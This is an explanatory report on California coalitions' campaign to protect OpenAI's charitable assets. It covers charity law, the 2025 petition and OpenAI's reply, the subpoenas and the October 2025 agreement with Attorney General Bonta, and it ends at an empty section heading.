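# California Nonprofit and Community Coalitions' Demands on OpenAI's Charitable Assets

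## OpenAI's nonprofit, California charity law and the first letter, 2015 to January 2025

EyesOnOpenAI is a coalition of California foundations, community groups and labor organizations that has campaigned since January 2025 over the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began as a charity, which still legally controlled the business when the campaign started. The coalition argues that the charity's assets belong to the public and that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has a duty to protect them. Its members want a board independent of the company to control the assets and the money to go to broad community benefit. A regulator could grant either demand without the other. In October 2025 Bonta agreed, on conditions, not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, but the argument over the money has continued.

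### From research laboratory to company

OpenAI, Inc. was incorporated as a Delaware nonprofit on December 8, 2015. Three days later, OpenAI (2015) announced that it would develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services and other backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) later reported receiving only $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. Cloud companies also contributed computing credits and discounts, worth $50 million or more each from Microsoft's Azure and from Google.

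A nonprofit's certificate of incorporation has a purpose clause, which fixes what its assets are for. OpenAI filed its certificate with California's charity registry as an attachment to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The 2015 clause stated the corporation's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" and said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which means publishing its code for anyone to use. Another article declared the property "irrevocably dedicated" to these purposes and barred private inurement, the legal term for income or assets going to any director, officer or private person.

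OpenAI's leaders came to think they needed around $10 billion for computing power, more than donations could provide. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a fixed multiple, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million stake could pay out $1 billion before any excess went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Most of the staff moved to the subsidiary, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

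In 2020 the nonprofit rewrote its purpose clause, and the coalition later set out the new text in the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The purpose became "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) This replaced an activity, funding research, with an outcome for the world. The new clause also let the corporation do research itself and support work on safety, education and economic policy. The nonprofit dropped the reference to open source and instead promised to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit when applicable, which a paid product could arguably satisfy.

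OpenAI's application for tax exemption is hard to reconcile with its statement that its words and approach changed in this period while its goal stayed the same. According to the Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI told the tax authorities in 2016 that regularly sharing its research was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open-source licenses. Donors up to 2020 gave under the older wording. The newer wording is broad enough that what the money may fund is open to dispute.

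The structure came under strain in November 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and then had to take him back. In October 2024 investors put $6.6 billion into the business, valuing it at $157 billion. The press reported that this investment would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a for-profit business within two years.

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI published its plan. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, those of people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares in it, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors at this scale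 wanted conventional stock, and that the plan would produce one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. As The Markup noted in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company*, OpenAI did not say outright that the nonprofit would lose control. The coalition understood the plan to mean that it would, which is the natural reading of "run and control".

### Charitable trust and the attorney general

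A charity, unlike a business, has no owners who can go to court if its managers misuse its property. The law therefore treats a charity's property as if it were held in trust, so the people in charge may use it only for the charity's declared purposes. San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners explained, citing a 1953 California Supreme Court decision, that a charity that accepts assets is bound as though a donor had expressly limited their use. The same reasoning covers what the charity makes with donations, so on the coalition's account, OpenAI's early research and inventions were charitable property just as much as the donated cash was.

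The beneficiary of such a trust is the public, and the attorney general enforces it on the public's behalf. The California Supreme Court confirmed that role in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* in 1964. A state statute allows the attorney general to investigate a charity's transactions, demand its records, summon people to testify under oath and take the charity to court.

Even by the coalition's account, the law allows a restructuring in which the nonprofit receives full market value, has an independent board and keeps to its purposes. Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, two specialists in nonprofit law at UCLA, took a stricter view in a Bloomberg Law article, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*. They argued that a nonprofit may abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, and that OpenAI faced none. They also wanted the nonprofit,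 whoever ended up running it, to keep the specific aim of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity.

California has authority over OpenAI, Inc. even though it is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the state of incorporation governs a corporation's internal business, such as its bylaws and board meetings. The coalition relied on a 2012 California appeal decision, *Lidow v. Superior Court*, under which the doctrine does not apply where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI had its headquarters in California from the start and built up its donations, staff and technology there. California's charity statute also covers out-of-state corporations that do business or hold property in the state for charitable purposes. OpenAI had registered under that statute in 2017, from an address in Mountain View, which made it hard to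 dispute that the statute applied. In its October 2025 agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI accepted that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, had opened her own review on October 9, 2024. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which Delaware News (2025) described in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

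### The health conversions of the 1990s

The coalition based its remedy on a series of cases in which nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. Lawyers call this kind of change a conversion, but OpenAI rejects that term for its own restructuring.

The largest case was Blue Cross of California, which in 1993 moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. State regulators at first approved the move without requiring any payment to charity, according to *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004), a survey by the health advocacy group Community Catalyst. The Department of Corporations, which then regulated health plans, later decided the deal had failed to protect the charitable assets. Blue Cross offered to put $100 million into a foundation. The commissioner refused, and the department hired independent consultants to value the company and advise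 on how new foundations should be run. Blue Cross eventually agreed to hand over all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion.

Even then, the money took time to arrive. In September 1995, Commissioner Gary Mendoza approved the $3.2 billion plan together with a merger between WellPoint and another insurer, but the merger fell through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Health Giants' Deal Off*. Regulators still required Blue Cross to dedicate its 80% stake in WellPoint to charity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996), and a financial restructuring that year allowed it to do so. The result was two foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. They had their own boards, but they received both cash and stock, so part of their wealth initially depended on WellPoint's share price.

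Health Net, another nonprofit health plan, had gone through a similar fight a few years earlier. Thirty-two of its managers proposed to take it over for $108 million, putting in $1.5 million themselves and leaving Health Net to pay the rest over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Buyout Team Resists Offers for Health Net*. Consumers Union, the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, objected that the price was far below the plan's value, and rival bidders appeared. When the state allowed the conversion in February 1992, it required that a new charity, the California Wellness Foundation, receive $300 million and 80% of the company's stock. The coalition has described the $300 million as cash, but a 1992 newspaper report quoted in InfluenceWatch's *California Wellness Foundation* gives the terms as $75 million at once and $225 million plus interest over 15 years. The stock mattered more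 in the long run, as the value of the transaction rose to more than $1 billion after later mergers, according to Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders.

When Colorado's Blue Cross plan took over Nevada's in 1996, Nevada officials neglected to value the Nevada plan before its charitable assets left the state. Nevada got $1.5 million for a children's health foundation, an amount that Governing, a magazine on state and local government, called a tiny fraction of the true charitable value.

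These cases give the coalition good support on valuation, because in both California conversions the insiders' first figure was far too low and outside pressure raised it. They are weaker as legal precedent for OpenAI. State law required a converting health plan to give its fair market value to charity, and the Department of Corporations had to approve the deal before it could close. In 1996 the legislature passed another law for health care that required public input, an independent valuation and the attorney general's written consent. The coalition cited no similar law for AI companies, so Bonta would have to rely on general charity law to get the same result.

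### The letter of January 29, 2025

Deputy attorney general Christopher Lamerdin had already written to OpenAI on December 6, 2024, as part of what Bonta's office called an ongoing investigation. According to The Markup, Lamerdin cited the "irrevocably dedicated" clause and asked about the restructuring plan, the value of the nonprofit's assets and how OpenAI meant to transfer them. He set a deadline of January 8. The office would not say whether OpenAI had answered.

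Meta, a competitor, had also written to Bonta in December, urging him to stop the change. The consumer group Public Citizen had been sending him letters for a year and had already presented Blue Cross as the model in one of them (Public Citizen, 2024).

The coalition's letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), therefore followed earlier requests. Its first page is misdated January 29, 2024; the later pages give 2025. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation and Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works to close the Latino wealth gap, signed first, followed by the heads of 25 other organizations. Some ran large grantmakers, such as the James Irvine Foundation and the California Community Foundation. Others led advocacy groups, including the Asian Law Caucus and TechEquity. No labor union signed, but labor leaders joined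 for the petition in April. The signers also included the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation, which would not exist if the state had approved the health conversions without conditions.

The signatories called OpenAI's plan "on its face, a violation" of charitable trust principles. They argued that a nonprofit's assets and operations must serve only its charitable purposes, while a PBC's managers must weigh those purposes against shareholders' returns. They added that only shareholders, and not even Delaware's attorney general, could enforce that balancing duty. If true, this would have been a serious weakness in OpenAI's plan, but the footnote cites no authority for it and ends with the placeholder "CITE".

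The coalition asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's past operations and its plans complied with charity law. It also asked him to go to court to block the restructuring until the charitable assets were safe, with an independent valuation and "governance independent from profit-seeking imperatives or incentives". In substance, this was a request for a settlement like the Blue Cross one. It is in some tension with the claim that the plan was unlawful on its face, because it accepts that some version of the restructuring could go ahead.

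Nobody outside OpenAI could say how much money was at stake. In its press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI's Charitable Assets* (2025), the coalition put the nonprofit's assets at up to $157 billion. That was investors' valuation of the whole business, and the nonprofit's share was not public. Public Citizen had based its estimate on the value of control. Buyers normally pay 20 to 30% of a company's worth for control, and 20% of the $150 billion valuation then under discussion was $30 billion. The nonprofit's own holding and its right to profits above the cap would add to that.

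The requests dealt with valuation and control but did not specify what the money should pay for. The letter's signatories hinted at an answer when they wrote of the public's interest in AI that serves California's communities, "particularly those most vulnerable to systemic inequities", and Blackwell used similar words in the press release. The signatories asked Bonta for a meeting and told him that a formal complaint would follow.

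## The April 2025 petition and OpenAI's reply

On April 9, 2025, Bonta received the formal complaint that the coalition had promised in January. It was a 29-page administrative petition that would oblige him to respond, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025). The January letter had mostly concerned OpenAI's plans, but the petition covered the nonprofit's whole history, and its signatories argued that the nonprofit had been failing to protect its assets for years.

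More than 50 organizations signed the petition, up from 27. Labor groups joined for the first time: the California Teamsters Public Affairs Council, the Western States Council of the United Food and Commercial Workers, and United Domestic Workers, Local 3930 of the public employees' union AFSCME. The coalition's press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, lists United Domestic Workers and Local 3930 as if they were two groups.

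OpenAI answered on May 15 with *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a 13-page letter from two outside law firms. The letter became public when the journalist Garrison Lovely obtained a copy and wrote about it in Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. Ten days before the reply, OpenAI had announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business after all, and much of the lawyers' argument depends on that change. The lawyers did not address Bonta's authority or whether California or Delaware law applied, writing that these questions were "not profitably addressed" while OpenAI was cooperating with both states.

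### The 2019 transfer and the firing of Sam Altman

The San Francisco Foundation and its fellow petitioners treated the 2019 move of staff, research and computing resources into the capped-profit subsidiary as a transfer of charitable property. The property included GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI Gym, a widely used toolkit for testing AI systems that learn by trial and error. The petitioners conceded that the transfer was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. They cited federal tax cases for the rule that a charity working through a business must keep control of it. By their reasoning, the arrangement was lawful only as long as the board actually controlled the subsidiary.

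The petitioners said the events of November 2023 showed that investors and staff would not let OpenAI's board use its control when the mission and profits conflicted. The board dismissed Altman that month, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Drawing on press reports, the petitioners said he had misled directors about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. Microsoft and most of the staff pressed for his return, and within four days the board had decided to rehire him. Directors who had opposed him resigned. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024.

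OpenAI's lawyers answered the point about the transfer by defending the price. They wrote that the nonprofit received a capped equity stake in return for its assets, on top of its right to profits above the cap. They said an independent valuer commissioned by the board had found this to be fair market value, but they did not name the valuer or give a figure. The petitioners had also complained that OpenAI should have reported the transfer to the attorney general. The lawyers replied that it had, but the filing they cited is a registration renewal from November 2020, about 20 months after the transfer.

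A fair price does not resolve the argument about control. The two sides were closer on control than the tone of the reply suggests, because OpenAI's lawyers quoted former employees who had called the 2019 structure a "fundamental safeguard" for the mission.

The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit had "emerged stronger than ever" from the events of November 2023. It had added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and set up a whistleblower hotline and a board committee on the mission. They said virtually all employees had supported Altman and there was "zero support" for the suggestion that money had motivated them. They also said Microsoft had never controlled OpenAI.

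The evidence about the motives for the firing is mixed. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or OpenAI's finances. That contradicts the petition, although OpenAI commissioned the review and released only the summary. The petitioners also carelessly wrote that directors had learned of the full release of GPT-2 from Twitter, but the headline of the article they cited is about the launch of ChatGPT.

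A former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman told Obsolete that a sale of employees' shares was under way at the time and that "people had millions of dollars on the line". The former employee also said that many colleagues did not trust Altman but thought the company would die unless they signed. This is one anonymous account, and it describes motives besides greed, but it is enough to make "zero support" an overstatement.

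The legal point does not depend on why the board dismissed Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and people with a financial interest in the business then got that lawful decision reversed in four days. OpenAI's lawyers described a larger and better-organized board but did not explain why it could resist such pressure when the old one had not. Still, one episode is weak evidence of a permanent loss of control. The directors kept their formal powers throughout and could have refused to take Altman back, at the risk of losing most of the staff to Microsoft.

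### What counts as a charitable asset

Much of the disagreement is about what the nonprofit owns. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that its charitable assets "consist principally of its equity interests" in the subsidiary. They argued that even if a trust covered everything the nonprofit had, it still held that equity, so nobody had diverted anything. The petitioners also counted the technology, the organization that produced it, and the right to direct both. If OpenAI is right, a regulator needs to check only that the nonprofit got enough shares. If the petitioners are right, that check is insufficient, because the nonprofit could hold a fair number of shares and still have lost most of what the public was owed.

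The lawyers also argued that the cases cited in the petition were nothing like OpenAI's. One involved telemarketing "boiler rooms" that raised money under false pretenses, and in another a charity had allegedly given its assets to its own members for nothing. These cases do differ from OpenAI's, but the petitioners cited them mainly for the general rule that a charity's assets are held in trust.

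OpenAI's lawyers added that a court was already considering whether an enforceable trust existed at all, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in January 2026 to throw out Musk's charitable-trust claim before trial. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk lost in May because he had sued too late, so the court never ruled on whether a trust existed. His claim would also have been an imperfect test of the coalition's case. OpenAI's lawyers described it as a dispute over a trust created by Musk's own donations, whereas the trust the coalition asserts comes from the nonprofit's charter and covers everything the nonprofit acquired.

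### The open-source commitment

Second, the petitioners claimed that OpenAI had diverted assets in 2020, when it removed from its purpose clause the promise to seek to open-source its technology. They argued that OpenAI could not use money donated before the change, or products developed with that money, for the new purpose. They said the motive was profit. The change came soon after Microsoft's first investment, and Microsoft later gained the exclusive right to offer OpenAI's technology as a paid service.

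The claim has weaknesses. The original promise was hedged enough to leave the directors considerable discretion. The evidence of motive is mostly timing. The petitioners also acknowledged "significant cause for concern about open source AI", so a director acting in good faith might have dropped the promise for safety reasons.

OpenAI's lawyers made none of these points, and they mentioned neither the amendment nor the cases on changes of purpose. They wrote as if the mission had always been the same, saying that the founders had "adopted the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity". That wording is close to the 2020 clause but does not appear in the 2015 one. The closest they came to an answer was saying that more than 500 million people were using ChatGPT and that OpenAI offered it free around the world. Free use is a public benefit, but unlike open source, it does not let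 people inspect or build on the underlying technology.

### Investors' profits and the Mozilla comparison

The petitioners' third claim was that OpenAI's division of profits was private inurement and violated the nonprofit's federal tax exemption, which requires a charity to operate exclusively for charitable purposes. Microsoft had invested $13 billion. By the petitioners' account, it would take 75% of profits until it recovered that sum and then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit received 2%. They wrote that courts look past formal controls to see who really benefits, and they cited a case in which the US Tax Court found that a nonprofit "was simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations" linked to it.

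The petitioners admitted that the terms of the Microsoft deals were not entirely public, and they took the percentages from investment columns and blog posts. OpenAI's lawyers neither confirmed nor disputed the 2% figure, though the company could easily have corrected it if it was wrong. They wrote that a charity may pursue its mission through a business, and that it is not misusing its assets just because employees and investors benefit. OpenAI had warned investors that the mission came first and that the company might never make a profit. That warning weakens the petitioners' further claim that the structure shielded investors from risk, since investors could lose what they had put in.

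The lawyers cited Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, as a lawful parallel. The nonprofit Mozilla Foundation controls a for-profit subsidiary, Mozilla Corporation, which earns revenue and has had commercial partners such as Google and Yahoo. This example supports the point that a charity may control a profitable business, but the petitioners had already accepted that about the 2019 structure. They objected to outside investors' claim on most of the profits, and the lawyers did not suggest that Google or Yahoo had such a claim on Mozilla's.

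OpenAI's lawyers had a stronger argument about jurisdiction. They noted that Bonta's office, when it refused in April to join Musk's lawsuit, had said that questions of tax exemption were for the Internal Revenue Service. The office refused because it did not see how the suit served the public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Bonta was therefore unlikely to act on the federal part of the claim, but he could still enforce the ban on private inurement in OpenAI's own certificate under state charity law.

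### Whether OpenAI was converting

As in January, the coalition proposed modeling a remedy on the health conversions of the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the comparison "misses the mark". They argued that the plan was a recapitalization, not a conversion, because the nonprofit would remain a nonprofit in control of the business and only its for-profit subsidiary would change form. They added that the earlier cases had relied on statutes that did not apply, and cited one that covers nonprofits operating health facilities.

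The second point is sound, since the coalition could cite no comparable statute for AI companies. A bill in the state assembly, AB 501, would have blocked OpenAI's conversion, but by April 2025 it had become a bill about aircraft liens, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*. The office of its sponsor, Diane Papan, said the policy was complex and needed more time. The petitioners, however, had argued that Bonta's authority came from general charity law, one of the subjects OpenAI's lawyers had declined to discuss.

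When the coalition filed its petition, OpenAI had not yet replaced its December plan. OpenAI's lawyers nonetheless wrote that it was "just not true" that the company proposed to end the nonprofit's control. Obsolete called this criticism puzzling, since the petitioners had accurately described the plan as it then stood.

The new plan also did not resolve one of the petitioners' objections. The January letter had made a claim about who could enforce a PBC's balancing duty without citing legal authority, which the petition supplied. The petitioners wrote that under Delaware's corporation law, only holders of a substantial stake can sue over that duty, and the directors owe no duty to the public. OpenAI's lawyers acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the three interests and relied on the nonprofit's power to appoint and remove them. They did not say how a member of the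 public or an attorney general could enforce the mission against the PBC itself.

### The relief sought and the disputed figures

The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate, using discovery and forensic accounting, what the nonprofit had owned and who had benefited from it. They then wanted him to sue for a court order halting the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with the concerns about assets, control and purpose. The court would also require a full accounting and a valuation of at least $97.4 billion, including the value of the nonprofit's right to control OpenAI. All the charitable assets would go to new or existing charities that were fully independent of the company and had strong boards. This went further than the January letter, which had asked for independent governance but had not asked Bonta to take all the assets from the existing nonprofit.

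The petitioners did not make clear who would control OpenAI. If "all charitable assets" included the right to direct OpenAI, an independent charity would control the company. In the press release, however, they asked for the transfer of the "assessed value" of the assets, which suggests that the company could pay to keep control. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation leaned toward the second reading. He told KQED that the coalition did not oppose conversions as such and wanted to make sure "that the assets are properly accounted for".

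In the same press release, the San Francisco Foundation put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion". That was investors' latest valuation of the whole company, including the interests of Microsoft, other investors and employees. The petition itself gives $300 billion only as the value of OpenAI. The foundation's figure is also hard to reconcile with the complaint about profits. If the nonprofit could expect only 2% of them, its economic stake was worth a small fraction of $300 billion, and the rest of any large valuation would have to come from the value of control or of undoing the earlier deals. The coalition published no calculation of either.

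The $97.4 billion figure was the amount that a group of investors led by Musk offered for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, an offer OpenAI rejected (Fortune, 2026). The offer was about a third of the company's valuation. The petitioners treated it as the minimum value of those assets, reasoning that a charity's assets must be worth at least what somebody has offered for them.

OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's offer "a sham bid by a financially motivated competitor", meant to disrupt the company's fundraising. They cited a news report that Musk would drop the offer if OpenAI abandoned its for-profit plan. In August 2025 Gonzalez Rogers allowed OpenAI to pursue a counterclaim over the bid, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). The ruling required Musk to answer the accusation but did not decide whether it was true. The condition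 shows that Musk wanted to stop the restructuring, but he might still have paid if OpenAI had accepted. Even so, an offer from a rival with other motives is a weak basis for a legal minimum.

The lawyers' stronger argument was that a nonprofit that keeps control does not need to be paid for it. But they also wrote that the nonprofit would exchange its existing economic interests for "a substantial equity stake" in the PBC. Someone would have to decide how large a stake was fair, and the reply gives no number.

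The dispute over the bid also worsened OpenAI's relations with the coalition. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the petitioners' positions "echo those of OpenAI's competitors who stand to gain from its downfall", and by Obsolete's count the lawyers named Musk nearly 20 times. Meanwhile, OpenAI was emailing individual members of the coalition to propose a partnership "built on trust, transparency, and shared goals". Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity complained that the company was "now implying that we are working with Musk". The petitioners had used Musk's offer as a benchmark and cited his court complaint, but OpenAI's lawyers produced no evidence that the coalition was working with him.

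### The former employees' letter

Two weeks after the petition, a different group wrote to Bonta and to Jennings in Delaware. Ten former OpenAI employees signed Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), along with law professors and AI researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, contrasted their concern about control of AGI with the coalition's focus on fair market value. "No sale price can compensate for loss of control", the signatories wrote, because no amount of money could buy the nonprofit the same influence over how the technology develops. They compared the plan to a nuclear-safety charity selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. They thought giving to health care, education and science might be worthwhile but would not serve OpenAI's specific purpose. They asked the attorneys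 general to keep the nonprofit in charge, with a board independent enough to stand up to management. This would have ruled out a well-funded conversion of the kind Blackwell was willing to accept.

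## Who controls the assets, May 2025 to late 2026

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI gave up its December 2024 plan. OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and become a large shareholder in the new public benefit corporation. Ordinary stock would replace the capped-profit system. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a field with many competitors. Dropping the caps also ended the nonprofit's right to profits above them.

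Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation replied that the announcement did not address "the independence from profit-seeking of the OpenAI nonprofit". According to the foundation's *News Round-Up*, he wanted OpenAI to hand its charitable assets to "an independent public trust completely separate from any for-profit interests".

The former employees who wrote to Bonta in April had asked him to keep the nonprofit in charge of OpenAI, so the announcement gave them much of what they wanted. The coalition, however, worried that directors who run both a charity and a company might put the company first when deciding what to do with the charity's wealth. A separate trust would avoid that conflict, but it would have no obvious way to steer OpenAI.

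Members of the coalition met Bonta in May and wrote to him again in June. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, they wanted an accurate valuation of the nonprofit's assets and the transfer of those assets to a separate nonprofit with a transparent process for choosing its board. That board would also have authority to monitor OpenAI's commercial operations. The magazine reported that the transfer would cover only assets "unrelated to its commercial operations". This limit is puzzling because nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth was its interest in those operations, and the magazine may have described the demand imprecisely.

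### Credit for the change of plan

The coalition has since claimed much of the credit for OpenAI's reversal. The Economic Security Project's press release *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) calls the coalition "one of the driving forces" that pushed Bonta to investigate, and says the investigation led OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control.

The dates do not fit the first part of that claim well. Bonta's office sent OpenAI questions in December 2024, almost two months before the coalition's first letter. In October 2025 Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in the spring of 2024 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Delaware had also been reviewing the plan since October 2024.

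OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk, who was suing it, and Meta, which had objected. The former employees' letter came less than two weeks before the reversal. ProMarket's *OpenAI Abandons Move to For-Profit Status After Backlash. Now What?* (2025) recounts the two events one after the other, but the sequence alone does not prove that the letter caused the change.

OpenAI credited "civic leaders" and its talks with the two attorneys general. It did not name the civic leaders, though the term would ordinarily include the coalition's members. The coalition most likely added to the pressure on officials who were already investigating and could delay the restructuring.

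### The subpoenas

As part of its litigation with Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including coalition members such as the San Francisco Foundation. It was looking for ties to Musk and sought the groups' internal communications about organizing and funding, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Advocates thought one of the world's most valuable companies was trying to intimidate them, and to discredit them by hinting that they worked with a rival. Robert Ross, a former head of the California Endowment who had served on OpenAI's own advisory commission, called the subpoenas "distressing".

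OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said the company wanted to know who funded its critics and whether those backers held stakes in competitors. She said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on that question, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

It was fair for OpenAI to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, since that could have mattered in the lawsuit between them. Some of OpenAI's demands seem to have gone well beyond that question. Nathan Calvin, an attorney at the advocacy group Encode, said OpenAI wanted his communications with California lawmakers about SB 53, the state's AI transparency law, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. It is hard to see how those related to Musk's lawsuit.

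### The agreement of October 27, 2025

Bonta and OpenAI settled the terms of the restructuring in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). OpenAI made a list of commitments, and in return Bonta promised not to object. Delaware's attorney general issued a parallel statement the next day, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

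The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it holds them, its board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. These powers do not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake, which The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts at 26%. The Foundation's board may give up the Class N shares. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to stop one.

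The terms are stricter on safety and security, where the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but may attend the PBC's board meetings as an observer.

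Kolter was the only director who did not sit on both boards, and the agreement gave OpenAI a year to have a second such director. Directors on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, including when to put the charity first, but the PBC's own chief compliance officer provides it together with outside lawyers.

The agreement also provides for continuing supervision. Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review changes that require notice, which are changes to control, the mission, the Class N rights or the location of the headquarters. The list does not include sales of the Foundation's ordinary shares, which make up most of its wealth.

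The agreement does not mention the 26% stake or put a value on anything. Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. OpenAI had said in May that independent financial advisers would support the size of the stake, but Fortune (2026) wrote that no independent appraiser had confirmed it was fair. Both statements could be true if the advisers worked for OpenAI. Bonta had his own advisers, but the agreement cites no valuation by them.

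Set against the petition's requests, the result looks like this:

| Request in the April 2025 petition | Terms of the agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An investigation with forensic accounting of what the nonprofit had owned | Bonta's office investigated, but the agreement contains no accounting | Granted in part |
| A court order halting the restructuring | Bonta agreed not to object | Refused |
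| A full valuation, including the value of control | Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance of fairness | Refused |
| Transfer of all charitable assets to independent charities | The existing nonprofit keeps its shares and its control | Refused |
| Strong boards independent of the company | A second nonprofit-only director within a year | Granted in part |
| Limits on using older assets for the purpose adopted in 2020 | The mission stays as worded in the current certificate | Refused |

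Bonta did obtain concessions the petitioners had not spelled out, notably the Class N powers and the safety terms. He said these concessions would ensure that charitable assets "are used for their intended purpose". The coalition commended him for listening. But Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, pointed out in the foundation's *News Round-Up* that the coalition had consistently asked for a fair, independent valuation and for independent governance. It got no valuation, and only one more director independent of the company's board.

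### Linking the Foundation's wealth to the company

OpenAI regards the close financial tie as an advantage. When he announced the restructuring, board chair Bret Taylor argued that the Foundation's stake would be worth more as the company succeeded, leaving more money for philanthropy. A stake in a fast-growing company can produce far more for charity than a cautious portfolio would. The stake had risen in value by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026), the group behind the former employees' letter, put it at close to $200 billion.

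The same tie would hurt the Foundation if AI companies lost value. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in January 2026 that the coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case an AI bubble burst. Fortune noted that the Foundation could sell its whole equity stake and still control the board through the Class N shares. OpenAI therefore cannot easily argue that the Foundation needs the equity to keep control, and has to defend holding it as an investment decision.

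Diversifying would protect the money, but the same people would still run both organizations. Observers have compared the OpenAI Foundation with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls pharmaceutical companies and spends its share of the proceeds on research and global health. Critics reply that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board. The example offers some support for OpenAI's position on concentrated wealth, since a large foundation can evidently depend on one business and still do useful work, but it supports the coalition's position on the boards.

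### The trial and the letters of May 2026

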